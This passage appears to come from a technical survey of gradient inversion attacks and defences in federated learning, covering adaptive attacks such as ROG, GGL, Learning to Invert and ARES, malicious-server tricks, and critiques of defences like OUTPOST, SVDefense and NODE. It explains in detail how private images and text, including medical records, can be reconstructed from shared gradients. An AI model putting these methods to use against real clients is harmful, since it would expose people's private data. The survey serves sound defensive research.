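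Clients that fine-tune large language models often send only a small part of the model. With LoRA, a common method, they freeze the original weights and train two thin matrices whose product is added to them. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) attacks such updates by restricting the search to the space that the gradient spans. It penalises guesses that drift in directions the gradient does not constrain, then orders the tokens by how well each one's gradient aligns with the gradient of the full text. It reports better reconstructions than seven earlier attacks, including when clients send only these small updates.

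*MineGrad* (2026) recovers tokens from LoRA gradients in simulated fine-tuning with 100 users. At rank 4, where each thin matrix is four numbers wide, it recovers four tokens from each encoder (one of the model's stacked blocks). Using several encoders at rank 2 gave the same reconstruction scores as one encoder at rank 16, and the scores fell for longer texts. A receiver with only one encoder's matrices would therefore learn a few words of a long text, but those words might include a name or a diagnosis.

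## Attacks adapted to the defence

Several defences described above failed once an attacker took them into account. Sparse Gradient Inversion ignored the weights that clients had withheld, the Bayesian attack on Soteria skipped the defended layer, and the attack on InstaHide took absolute values to undo the random sign flips. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks. The server usually knows the defence, because it coordinates the training and has to know how to read the clients' messages.

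### The adaptive objective

Most adaptive attacks extend gradient matching in the same way. Let $\hat g$ be the message the server received and $\mathcal{T}$ the defence, a function that turns a gradient into a message. The attacker computes the gradient of a candidate record x′, applies $\mathcal{T}$ to it and compares the result with $\hat g$. A penalty R steers the search away from candidates that don't look like real records:

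$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(\mathcal{T}(\nabla_w \ell(x', y'; w)),\; \hat g\big) + \lambda R(x')$$

D is a distance between two messages, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With no defence, no penalty and squared distance as D, this is DLG.

If the client in the running example withholds its two smallest entries, it sends (0, −0.36, 0, −0.40). An attacker who treats the zeros as real values finds that the image (0, 0.9, 0) matches perfectly and the true record (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) does not. If the attacker compares only the non-zero positions, the true record matches perfectly, but so does any other image whose second pixel is 0.9. The attacker can eliminate some of these by applying the client's pruning rule to each candidate's gradient. For example, an image whose first pixel is 1 would have a first entry of −0.40, so the client would have sent that entry instead of the second. The attacker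 has to rely on the penalty R to choose among the rest.

An attacker can often estimate a defence's settings from the gradients a client sends. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the pruning rate from the share of non-zero entries, the clipping limit from the length of each layer's gradient, and Soteria's mask from the zeros in a fully connected layer's gradient.

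If the client adds noise after pruning, the zeros disappear and the attacker no longer knows the mask. The attacker can then assign each entry a probability of having been withheld, as the Bayesian attack does, or average the distance D over many random draws of $\mathcal{T}$. Luo, Yau and Song point out in *SVDefense* that this averaging does not work against additive noise. With squared distance, fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of d entries raises every candidate's average distance by the same amount, $d\sigma^2$, so the ranking of the candidates does not change, and the noise in the client's actual message remains.

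An attacker can't recover additive noise by searching for it together with the image. The noise adds one unknown for each entry of the message, so any image would fit the message with a suitable choice of noise. The same search can succeed against PRECODE, which draws only a few hundred random numbers per record.

An attacker can reduce the effect of noise by combining the many gradient entries that depend on the same pixel. Suppose a fully connected first layer has 100 active outputs with error signals of 0.4, and the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry. If the attacker can estimate the error signals well, combining the 100 entries for a pixel gives its value to within about 0.025. With ten times as much noise, the uncertainty is 0.25, about as large as the error of a blind guess. The Bayesian objective accounts for the noise level by dividing the squared distance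 by $2\sigma^2$. Ten times the noise therefore reduces the weight of the observed gradient to a hundredth, and the result depends mostly on the attacker's prior expectations about images.

### ROG: fewer unknowns and a repair step

Biswas and colleagues and Fenoglio and colleagues both tested their systems with ROG, short for reconstruction from obfuscated gradients. The attack comes from *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, by Yue, Jin and colleagues. It has three steps:

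1. The attacker works out the label and starts from a random image, shrunk by a factor of four in each direction. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 unknown values, and the shrunken version has 3,072.
2. The attacker enlarges the small image, computes its gradient and adjusts the small image to bring that gradient closer to the client's.
3. After about 100 iterations, the attacker passes the enlarged result through a neural network that has learned to repair blurred and noisy photographs.

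The images were blurry and distorted without the repair network, but showed some structure. Without the shrinking, they were unrecognisable even after 20,000 iterations and repair. With both additions, the average LPIPS fell from 0.7 to 0.2.

Each client in these experiments trained on 16 ImageNet photographs for five local epochs, mostly with LeNet and without batch normalisation. ROG produced images similar to the originals when clients rounded each entry to 3 bits and when they withheld the smallest 95% of entries. It also worked against Soteria at a pruning rate of 80% and against PRECODE.

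ROG is less adaptive than these results suggest. Its matching step usually leaves out $\mathcal{T}$ and compares the candidate's plain gradient with the defended one, so the attack relies on its smaller search space and repair network. The exception is when a client sends only the signs of its gradient entries. The sign function jumps between −1 and 1 and gives the search no slope to follow, so Yue and colleagues apply the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve between the same two values, to the candidate's gradient. The resulting images had poor contrast but showed the main objects and the background.

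ROG was also tested against FedCDP, which clips each record's gradient to length 4 and adds Gaussian noise. When the noise was as strong as the gradient, ROG recovered most of the structure of the images. When the noise had 100 times the gradient's power, it recovered only some of the structure, but the model's accuracy also dropped severely.

Yue and colleagues list epsilons from 108 for the strongest noise down to 1.0 for the weakest. This order must be reversed, since more noise gives a smaller epsilon. With the order corrected, ROG's clear success came at an epsilon of about 108, where differential privacy gives no meaningful guarantee, and FedCDP held up fairly well at an epsilon of 1.

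Larger batches also limited the attack. With 128 photographs in a batch, the best 16 reconstructions were meaningful and the worst 16 were almost unrecognisable.

### GGL: searching a generator's pictures

Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL), an attack by Li and colleagues, uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The attacker searches for the z whose picture would produce a message closest to the one observed, so G(z) replaces the candidate x′ in the objective. The penalty R keeps z within the range the generator was trained on. GGL applies $\mathcal{T}$ to the candidate's gradient, using settings estimated from the message.

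On ImageNet, searching for z by gradient descent, the usual method, recovered only the class, with an LPIPS of 0.80. An evolution strategy reduced the LPIPS to 0.57 by drawing many versions of z, keeping those that matched best and drawing the next set near them.

Li and colleagues gave the attacker the gradient of a single image from an untrained ResNet-18 and tested four defences: Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, clipping to length 4, withholding the smallest 90% of entries, and Soteria at a pruning rate of 80%. On ImageNet, GGL's reconstructions had an LPIPS between 0.52 and 0.59, where lower means closer to the original image. Four older attacks scored 0.87 or more against every defence except clipping, where the cosine attack scored 0.75. On CelebA, GGL scored between 0.16 and 0.26, and the older attacks mostly scored about 0.8.

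Clipping had no effect on the cosine attack, which ignores the gradient's length. On CelebA, that attack reached 12.7 dB against clipped gradients, while GGL reached 11.2 dB. Combining clipping with noise made the reconstruction worse than either defence did alone.

When clients used a defence, GGL recovered hair style, skin colour, head position and background colour, but not exact faces. It also recovered gender, but in this experiment gender was the label, which the attacker had already read from the last layer. Its reconstructions of photographs unlike the generator's training data were wrong. In one example, it left out a person photographed with a Bernese mountain dog.

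### Learning to Invert

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Invert*, replaced the search with a trained neural network. The server takes images of its own, computes each one's gradient at the current global model and applies the defence to get the message a client would send. It trains the network on these pairs to turn a message back into its image, then feeds the network the client's real message.

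The attacker only has to be able to run $\mathcal{T}$, which does not need to be smooth. Unknown masks and noise need no special treatment because the network trains on many random examples. However, the network fits one version of the global model, so the server would need to retrain it for a later round. Training took about 1.5 hours on one GPU.

Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images for training. They compared their attack with two others that they had adapted to the defences, the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues and an attack that searches a generator's output. The table gives the mean squared error for single images, where a lower value means less privacy.

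| Model and attack | No defence | Signs only | 99% withheld | Noise, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, cosine attack | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| LeNet, generator search | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| LeNet, Learning to Invert | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| ResNet-20, cosine attack | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.133 |
| ResNet-20, generator search | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
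| ResNet-20, Learning to Invert | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

Guessing the dataset's average colour for every image gives an error of about 0.06. With one exception, the older attacks did worse than this against every defence, so they could not have shown whether the defended gradients still contained the images. Learning to Invert did clearly better than the guess in every setting tested, so none of the defences stopped it, although withholding 99% of the gradient entries hindered it most.

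With 5,000 images, the attack did nearly as well as with the 50,000 used in the main experiment, and with 500 it still beat the older attacks on defended gradients. When the server had only images from other classes, the attack's error was very high. Wu and colleagues then added artificial images with the same statistics of fine and coarse detail as real ones, which lowered the error on LeNet to 0.036 for sign compression, 0.045 for pruning and 0.029 for noise.

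For text, the attack targeted BERT on single sentences from CoLA, with the word-embedding layer frozen. The gradient has about 86 million entries, so the attack assigned each entry at random to a bin and summed each bin, which reduced the network's input to 1% of its original size. The trained network put 62% of tokens in the right place with no defence, 64% when clients shared only the signs of the gradient, 59% when they withheld 99% of its entries, and 54% when they added noise of standard deviation 0.001. An earlier attack, TAG, never exceeded 9%. These percentages probably include the markers that begin, end and pad each sentence, which are easy to guess. With 99% of entries withheld, the attack reconstructed "the weights made the rope stretch over the pulley" as "the weights kept the rope stretched broke the pulley".

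### How much comes from the gradient

Each of these attacks combines the client's message with knowledge of what images or sentences look like, so a sharp reconstruction may contain little information from the client. To separate the two contributions, researchers can run the attack on a message that contains no information.

When Fenoglio and colleagues tested ERIS, they also ran ROG on random numbers as a control. ROG scored hardly better with an eighth of the gradient than with random numbers, so nearly all of both scores must come from the repair network and the search method. With random numbers, ROG's LPIPS was 0.572, better than the 1.409 that Yue and colleagues measured for an image of plain noise. The two experiments used different images, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that ROG's repair step can improve the score just by making noise look like a photograph.

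GGL depends even more on its prior. In the ERIS tests, only random numbers made its score clearly worse, perhaps mainly because the attacker then infers the wrong label. Yue and colleagues found that a random ImageNet photograph of the right class has an average LPIPS of 0.631. GGL's 0.52 to 0.59 against the four defences is only slightly better, though the two groups may not have computed LPIPS the same way. GGL's ImageNet results are therefore good evidence that the class leaks, but only weak evidence that the photograph does.

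Pixel scores can also miss real leaks. Yue and colleagues took ROG's reconstruction of a robin photograph and searched a generator's outputs for a realistic picture close to it. The PSNR fell from 20.8 dB for ROG's picture to 15.3 dB for the generated one. But when an image classifier tagged the original and each reconstruction, the overlap with the original's tags, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.60. An unrelated photograph of the same class scores about 0.25, so by this measure ROG's own picture disclosed nothing beyond the species, although it was closer to the original pixel by pixel.

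A trained network is also hard to judge without a control. On ResNet-20 with four images per batch, Learning to Invert had errors between 0.035 and 0.039, with and without a defence. These errors are lower than those from guessing the average colour, but a network that always returned the same four typical pictures might also beat that guess if its pictures were matched to the real images in the best order.

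For text, Wu and colleagues trained their attack network on random words drawn with realistic frequencies, so it could not learn grammar. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it recovered between 86% and 91% of tokens under all three defences and without one, compared with between 71% and 90% for a network trained on real sentences. Most of the recovered text must therefore have come from the gradient. The attacked model was a small transformer that predicts the next word, and its gradient reveals more than BERT's because the labels are the text itself.

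### Malicious servers

A malicious server can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing the model so that the gradient contains separate records. *Robbing the Fed* does this by inserting a layer. *ARES*, by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, reviews the later attacks and proposes one that changes only the weights and biases, so clients receive the architecture they expect.

The method of separating records works as follows. The server gives every output of a fully connected layer the same weights, so all of them compute the same score for a record, and it sets the biases so that each output switches on at a different score. Take the two records from the running example, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.7), and let the score be the sum of the pixels, 1.6 and 1.4. One output switches on above 1.3 and another above 1.5. If each record's error signal is the same at both outputs, the summed gradients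 are:

| Output | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Records that switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.3 | −0.14, −0.37, −0.27 | −0.50 | Both |
| Above 1.5 | −0.08, −0.36, −0.20 | −0.40 | The first |
| Difference | −0.06, −0.01, −0.07 | −0.10 | The second |

Dividing the last two rows by their bias gradients gives both records exactly. Averaging over the batch would scale every entry equally, so the division would give the same result.

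In an image classifier, this layer comes after the convolutional layers, so the server recovers features instead of pixels. Trap Weight, an earlier attack, sets the convolutions to pass the image through unchanged, but the ReLU activations then remove all negative values, which make up about half of a normalised image. Gong and colleagues use random weights in the first convolutional layer and solve for the image from the recovered features. There may be fewer usable features than pixels, so many images fit. Gong and colleagues choose the image with the fewest non-zero coefficients in a suitable code, similar to those used to compress photographs, by penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For example, if the only equation were a + 2b = 4, this penalty would choose a = 0 and b = 2.

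On a four-layer convolutional network with ImageNet batches of 32, ARES reached 105 dB, compared with 17 dB for *Robbing the Fed* without its inserted layer. With batches of 256, ARES reached 42 dB and *Robbing the Fed* 15 dB. FedLeak (2025), the best attack in the comparison that did not modify the model, reached 19 dB with batches of 32 and 64 but produced no recognisable images at 256.

Gong and colleagues tested ARES against five kinds of defence:

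- With Laplace noise at an epsilon of 10, ARES still reached about 20 dB. Stronger noise significantly reduced the model's accuracy.
- Fewer bits per entry and higher pruning rates both made the images worse. ARES still beat *Robbing the Fed* in these tests, by a factor of five and three in PSNR on the convolutional network. Ratios of a logarithmic score are hard to interpret.
- Against automatic transformation search, it reached 87 dB on CIFAR-10. This is the match with the transformed image, so the server still lacks whatever the transformation removed, such as the part of the picture lost in a shift.
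- Against secure aggregation with ten clients, it reached 54 dB for 320 images in total. The server used a technique from the earlier attack LOKI and sent each client a model with different convolutional filters switched on. The clients' gradients then occupied different positions in the sum and did not mix.

The ARES experiments did not include Soteria, Dual Gradient Pruning or any of the systems that split updates. Pruning stopped a malicious server in the experiments by Xue and colleagues, but that server used *Robbing the Fed*, not ARES. ARES also relies on clients not inspecting the weights. A layer with identical rows is easy to detect. A model that contains one would probably classify a client's records poorly, though poor accuracy is normal in the first round.

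### Why defences tuned to one attack fail

Designers typically test a defence against an existing attack, strengthen the defence until the reconstructions become unrecognisable, and recommend that setting. This stops the attack, but the setting may be far weaker than the one needed to remove the information. A fixed rule such as sign compression can only remove information from a gradient. The best attacker can do no better with the signs than with the full gradient, because anyone who has the gradient can compute its signs.

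An optimal attack would do at least as well with full gradients as with only their signs, but actual attacks often do worse. On ResNet-20, Learning to Invert had an error of 0.018 with the full gradient and 0.013 with the signs. On WikiText, TAG recovered 74% of tokens from full gradients and 100% from signs. Wu and colleagues explain that the sign objective happened to suit the search better than the one designed for full gradients. Because these attacks are so far from optimal, their failure against a defence does not show that the defence is safe.

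Luo, Yau and Song measured how much a small adaptation changes the result. They attacked MNIST images with the ordinary cosine attack and then with a version adapted to each defence, using the strengths that the defences' designers recommend:

| Defence | Adaptation | PSNR, ordinary attack (dB) | PSNR, adapted attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 90% withheld | Prune the candidate's gradient in the same way | 12.9 | 36.1 |
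| Soteria, 80% of the layer | Prune the candidate's gradient in the same way | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Dual Gradient Pruning, 80% withheld | Prune the candidate's gradient in the same way | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| CENSOR, active for five epochs | Wait until the defence stops | 8.2 | 16.4 |

Dual Gradient Pruning had the lowest score of the three pruning defences against the ordinary attack, but all three were almost equally weak against the adapted one. Ranking defences by their scores against an ordinary attack can therefore mostly reflect how much each defence disrupts that particular attack.

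A defence can help the attacker. Using ImageNet photographs and a LeNet model, Luo, Yau and Song's adapted attacks scored 17.2 dB against clients without a defence and 28.7 dB against clients using PRECODE. PRECODE probably helped because it adds fully connected layers, whose gradients are easy to invert.

Additive noise held up better, but its measured protection also depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.03 limited the cosine attack to 12.8 dB, hardly better than guessing the average colour. Learning to Invert reached 15.9 dB even with noise at a scale of 0.1. Even the weaker noise reduced accuracy on a spoken-keyword task from 78.0% to 53.5%.

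An attacker who has data like the client's may still have reason to attack, because that data does not include the client's own records. A hospital's server may have thousands of public X-rays and still learn something new from a particular patient's. Luo, Yau and Song overlook this when they consider Learning to Invert unrealistic on the grounds that such an attacker would have little reason to attack. The attack also worked on LeNet with only 500 suitable images.

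Their own defence may have a similar weakness. The client uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's gradient matrix into components and sends only the strongest. They argue that this changes every entry irreversibly and leaves nothing for an attacker to adapt to. But if a client trains on one record, every row of a fully connected layer's gradient is a multiple of the same input, so the matrix has only one component. In the running example, a two-class output layer has the rows (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and (0.08, 0.36, 0.20). Keeping the strongest component leaves both rows unchanged, so an attacker can still recover the layer's input up to a scale factor. With larger batches, an attacker could apply the same truncation to the candidate's gradient, following the general recipe.

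Strong attacks can make a defence look weaker than it is if they assume too much in the attacker's favour. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* found in 2021 that some attacks of the time were much weaker without their assumptions, and that a suitable combination of defences weakened them even with those assumptions. The 2022 attacks by Yue, Li, Wu and their colleagues used untrained or small networks, single images or small batches, or a server with data similar to the client's.

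## Defences that choose where and how strongly to perturb

A client that adds the same noise to every entry of its update perturbs many entries that reveal little, and the noise in those entries still lowers accuracy. Several groups have therefore tried to measure leakage first and perturb most where it is greatest. Soteria, with its scores, and PriPrune, with its learned mask, already chose which entries to withhold in this way. Newer methods estimate leakage differently, and one has the client attack its own images.

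With uniform noise, the client fixes the noise level before it looks at its records, so the level reveals nothing about them and a formal guarantee is possible. Methods that adapt the noise can easily lose this advantage, because a level set by looking at the records also reveals information about them. A level that depends only on the global model avoids this problem, because the server already has that model.

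### Noise derived from a bound on the attacker's error

Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024), in *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, start from a lower limit on any attacker's expected squared error. Liu and colleagues had used a local approximation of this limit. For an input of N numbers and independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$ in gradient entry i, the limit is

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{N^2}{\sum_i s_i^2/\sigma_i^2 + N P}$$

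$s_i$ measures how strongly entry i responds to changes in the input, and P measures how much the attacker already knows about such inputs. Noise raises the limit most when added to entries with a large $s_i$.

Noise also makes the loss after a training step less predictable, by an amount proportional to the sum of $g_i^2\sigma_i^2$. For a fixed total of this cost, the limit is highest when

$$\sigma_i^2 = \lambda\,\frac{s_i}{|g_i|}$$

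where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Small entries that respond strongly to the image get the most noise.

In the running example, the gradient is (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20, −0.40). If the error signal is treated as fixed at −0.40, each weight entry is equally sensitive to its own pixel, and the bias entry does not depend on the pixels. The noise variances are then 5$\lambda$, 1.1$\lambda$, 2$\lambda$ and 0. For the same harm to training, the lower bound on reconstruction error for an attacker with no prior knowledge is about 2.5 times as high as with uniform noise.

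However, these variances are $\lambda$ divided by the pixel values, so they leak information about the image. If the layer has 100 active outputs, each pixel sets the variance of 100 entries. When the noise is strong, the server can average the squares of those entries to estimate the variance, and so the pixel, to within about 14%. This recovers the whole image to that accuracy, apart from its overall brightness, and a larger $\lambda$ does not help. The theorem avoids this leak by averaging $s_i$ and $g_i$ over all possible inputs, but that takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues compute both from the client's own batch. The client estimates $s_i$ from ten random directions, which would blur the recovered image without hiding it.

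Their version of DP-SGD has a similar flaw. It clips each entry separately and adds no noise to entries at the clipping limit, because small changes in the image do not change them. The server sees the exact limit value in those positions and can infer with certainty that the true entry was at least that large, which differential privacy rules out for any finite epsilon.

The pruning rule uses the same ratio, $s_i/|g_i|$. The theorem's statement withholds the entries with the smallest ratio, but its proof withholds those with the largest, as the argument requires. The formula for the experiments matches the theorem's statement, so it is unclear which version the experiments used.

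Chen and colleagues tested only the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues, which they chose because it treats all entries alike. An attacker who knew the rule would instead give more weight to the entries with less noise. On MNIST, withholding 80% of entries by their rule protected images about as well as withholding the smallest 90%, and the model trained faster. On CIFAR-10, their rule at 70% did better than ordinary pruning at 90%. They compared privacy with utility using training loss on 64 MNIST images and eight CIFAR-10 images, so the effect on test accuracy is unknown. Computing every $s_i$ exactly for a 32 × 32 image would also take about 3,000 times the model's memory.

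### OUTPOST: the spread of the weights

In *More Than Enough Is Too Much*, Wang, Hugh and Li doubt that clients in real systems need heavy protection. They found that published attacks often used networks initialised with an unusually wide spread of weights. Some also computed the client's gradient with the network in evaluation mode, which changes how batch normalisation works. The cosine attack failed on untrained ResNets when the network was in training mode, as it would be on a real client.

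They designed OUTPOST to be cheap. In local step i, the client does the following:

1. It decides at random whether to perturb this step, with probability 1/(1 + 0.1i). It always perturbs the first step.
2. It sets the smallest 80% of the gradient entries in each layer to zero.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the 40% of entries with the highest Fisher information, an estimate of how much a parameter matters to the loss.
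4. It updates its local model with the perturbed gradient.

For layer l, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$0.8 \times \mathrm{Var}(w_l)$$

where $w_l$ are the layer's current weights. Weights spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, as in the published attacks, give 0.067. The usual starting weights for a layer with 768 inputs give about 0.00035, which would hardly change the entries in the running example. A client with such a model relies mostly on pruning.

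The decay restarts in every round. A client with 500 images, batches of 32 and five local passes takes about 80 steps and perturbs about 22 of them. Wang and colleagues leave the other steps unperturbed because they found that updates leak less after several local steps.

In the first step, the noise level depends only on the global model, so it reveals nothing about the client's data. But the client chooses which entries to perturb by estimating Fisher information from squared gradients, which picks roughly the largest entries. Their positions therefore carry information about the data, as they do in top-k pruning.

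With 100 clients, OUTPOST lowered accuracy by 3.28% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and by 2.19% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues tested DLG, the cosine attack and Fishing, in which a malicious server changes the classification layer to isolate one image's gradient. They report sufficient protection against all three, but did not adapt any of the attacks to OUTPOST.

Other groups obtained very different results:

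| Test | Accuracy or F1, undefended | With OUTPOST | PSNR or SSIM of reconstruction, undefended | With OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Yau and Song, CIFAR-10, cosine attack | – | similar to undefended | 23.9 dB | 18.0 dB |
| Jiang and colleagues, chest X-rays, generator attack | 0.978 | 0.972 | 15.1 dB | 15.2 dB |
| Ren and Zhang, CIFAR-10, CI-Net attack | 91.2% | 61.7% | 0.987 | 0.940 |

F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one score. Jiang and colleagues started from a model pre-trained on ImageNet. Its weights are probably narrowly spread, so OUTPOST would have added almost no noise. In the CIFAR-10 test in the last row, clients took one local step per round. OUTPOST always perturbs the first step, so the decay never began, which may explain the large loss of accuracy.

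### The shadow defence: a client that attacks itself

Jiang and colleagues locate sensitive regions in the image instead of the gradient. The client first trains a generator on public images and finds, for each of its own images, the input that makes the generator's picture most similar. This generator is the shadow model, which stands in for an attacker. The client then takes five steps:

1. It trains its local model once as a trial, which yields the gradient and normalisation statistics that an attacker would see.
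2. It adjusts the generator until its picture matches the gradient, the statistics and the real image.
3. It compares the generated picture with the real one and assigns the most noise to the pixels the generator reproduced best.
4. It reduces the noise in the regions that matter most for the diagnosis, which it finds with Grad-CAM++, a method for mapping what a classifier responds to.
5. It adds the noise to the image, trains on the result and sends that update.

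If N′ is the noise map after step 4, the client adds

$$N = 0.19\,e^{t/T}\,\frac{\max(x)}{\max(N')}\,N'$$

in round t. The strongest noise therefore rises from 19% of the image's brightest value to 52% by the last round. Jiang and colleagues increase the noise because normalisation statistics become more accurate during training and help the attacker more. The client stops updating the generator after 20 rounds to save time.

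The experiments used nine clients, one of which held a single image. On chest X-rays, F1 fell from 0.978 to 0.967. Against an attack that searches a generator's output, PSNR fell from 15.1 to 11.4 dB. Against an attack that adjusts the image directly, PSNR stayed at about 17.1 dB but LPIPS rose from 0.448 to 0.710, so the noise damaged the structure of the rebuilt image more than its average pixel accuracy. On photographs of the eye, F1 fell from 0.870 to 0.861. On photographs of faces, the loss of accuracy was very large.

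Jiang and colleagues use a shadow model to imitate an attacker, but they did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about this model. The published formulas contain no random draw, so the image, the generator and the classifier determine the noise map. A server with a similar generator could guess an image, compute its noise map and check whether the image plus the noise would produce the update. Jiang and colleagues expect histogram equalisation, which spreads the noise more evenly over the image, to be hard to reverse unless the attacker knows the mapping, but an adaptive attacker would know it.

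### SVDefense: a threshold for each client

SVDefense protects the gradient by keeping only the strongest components of each layer's matrix. Luo, Yau and Song found that images are easier to reconstruct from clients whose data come mostly from a few classes. Such clients also have gradients whose strength lies in few components, so SVDefense uses this concentration to set the strength of protection:

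1. The client multiplies each row of the layer's update by the row's length, so that long rows count for more.
2. It splits the result into components and computes each one's share of the total squared strength.
3. It computes the entropy H of these shares, which is low when a few components dominate.
4. It keeps the strongest components until their combined share exceeds the threshold $1 - e^{-0.3H}$.
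5. It sends these components, the row lengths and H. The server undoes the scaling and gives clients with a high H more weight in the average.

With 100 equally strong components, the threshold is 0.749 and the client keeps 75. With ten, the threshold is 0.499 and the client keeps five. With one, as for a single record, the threshold is zero, but the client still sends that component.

The extra numbers in step 5 leak information too. The server can learn from H how unbalanced a client's classes are, which in a hospital might reveal what condition most of its patients have. The row lengths are exact, and in an output layer with three or more classes, the correct class normally has the longest row for a single record, so the server can read the label.

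SVDefense reduced the PSNR of the cosine attack from 36.9 to 8.6 dB on EMNIST. A model trained on spoken keywords was slightly more accurate with SVDefense than with no defence, probably because the server gave more weight to clients with balanced data, which it did not do for the undefended model. SVDefense also reduced communication by 24% to 49%. Its privacy theorem sets an upper limit on the attacker's error, like the theorem for Dual Gradient Pruning, so it does not rule out an accurate attack.

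### NODE: noise at a fixed angle

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Lianhai Ren and Chi Zhang (2026) treat a defence as a controller that takes the true gradient at each training step and returns the one the client will send. They ask whether training still reaches the same loss and how far the attacker's reconstructed image must be from the real one. Noise of constant size prevents training from reaching the same loss, because gradients shrink during training until the noise outweighs them.

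Their method, NODE, makes the noise proportional to the gradient. The client draws a random vector, removes the part that points along the gradient g, and is left with a perpendicular vector v. It then rescales v and adds it:

$$g' = g + \lVert g\rVert \tan\theta\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the cosine similarity $\alpha = \cos\theta$ between the true gradient and the message. The noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 9.9 times as long at $\alpha = 0.1$.

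Making the noise perpendicular to the gradient changes little in a large model. With 11 million parameters, ordinary random noise of the same length would typically shift the message along the gradient by only about 0.15% of the gradient's length, so the benefit must come mainly from shrinking the noise as the gradient shrinks. Ren and Zhang prove that training converges for strongly convex losses, but their theorem requires a learning rate at most 1/25 of the noiseless limit at $\alpha = 0.2$, and 1/100 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

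They also claim the same differential privacy guarantee as DP-SGD, assuming that no record's gradient is longer than a fixed multiple of the average gradient. This assumption can fail late in training, when large gradients from different records cancel out. A more basic problem is that the message always has length $\lVert g\rVert/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the client in the running example sends a message of length 2.90. If it instead held the record (0.6, 0.1, 0.7), whose gradient is (−0.06, −0.01, −0.07, −0.10), the length would be 0.68. The server can tell the two datasets apart with certainty from the length, so no finite epsilon holds.

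Ren and Zhang tested DLG, iDLG, the cosine attack, an attack with a diffusion model, and CI-Net, which uses a large generative network to rebuild images. Their three clients each took one local step on batches of 16 images. On CIFAR-10, NODE at $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered CI-Net's SSIM from 0.987 to 0.079 and accuracy from 91.2% to 89.3%. Against the diffusion attack, NODE at $\alpha = 0.2$ gave an SSIM of 0.161, about the same as the 0.158 from withholding the smallest 90% of entries.

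None of these attacks used knowledge of the rule. An adaptive attacker could search for images whose gradient has the right length and a cosine similarity of exactly $\alpha$ with the message. A random direction in 11 million dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.0003, so the true batch would stand out if the search came near it.

### Comparison with uniform noise

The papers that introduced the shadow defence, SVDefense and NODE each compare their method with uniform noise. In the table, this is strong noise on the images for the shadow defence and noise on the gradient for the other two.

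| Measure | No defence | Uniform noise | Chosen perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow defence, chest X-rays: F1 | 0.978 | 0.867 | 0.967 |
| Shadow defence, chest X-rays: LPIPS (higher is more private) | 0.385 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| SVDefense, spoken keywords: accuracy | 78.0% | 53.5% | 79.9% |
| SVDefense, CIFAR-10: PSNR (lower is more private) | 23.9 dB | 12.8 dB | 12.5 dB |
| NODE at 0.2, CIFAR-10: accuracy | 91.2% | 85.1% | 90.3% |
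| NODE at 0.2, CIFAR-10, CI-Net: SSIM (lower is more private) | 0.987 | 0.293 | 0.242 |

The chosen perturbations gave much better accuracy than uniform noise at similar scores against these attacks. But the uniform noise in these tests did not provide the privacy guarantee that is its main advantage. Ren and Zhang used noise with a standard deviation of 0.4% of the clipping length, which puts epsilon above 100 for a single message. Luo, Yau and Song describe adding noise but not clipping, and noise provides no such guarantee without a limit on the gradient's length. Noise strong enough for a useful epsilon would reduce accuracy further, but it would also protect against untried attacks.

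Only Luo, Yau and Song tested their own method, SVDefense, against an attacker with full knowledge of it. They ran the Learning to Invert attack against SVDefense and several other defences. On CIFAR-10, the attack's reconstructions reached a PSNR of 14.3 dB against SVDefense and 17.1 dB against OUTPOST, with Gaussian noise in between. The mean squared error against SVDefense was 0.047, lower than the 0.06 or so from guessing the average colour, so the attack still recovered some of the image.

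## How privacy and accuracy are measured

OUTPOST reduced accuracy only slightly in its designers' tests on CIFAR-10 but severely in Ren and Zhang's, probably because the two groups set up local training differently. Many other disagreements about defences also come from how researchers set up their tests.

Researchers usually compare a new defence with FedAvg on one or two image datasets, most often MNIST and CIFAR-10. They train a small network, run one or two published attacks on the clients' updates, and report one privacy score, such as LPIPS or MIA accuracy, alongside the model's test accuracy. Each of these choices can exaggerate the threat or the protection.

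### What the attacker knows

Many designers test their defences against the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues. Huang, Gupta and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that this attack relies on the exact normalisation statistics of the client's batch and the correct labels, both of which are private.

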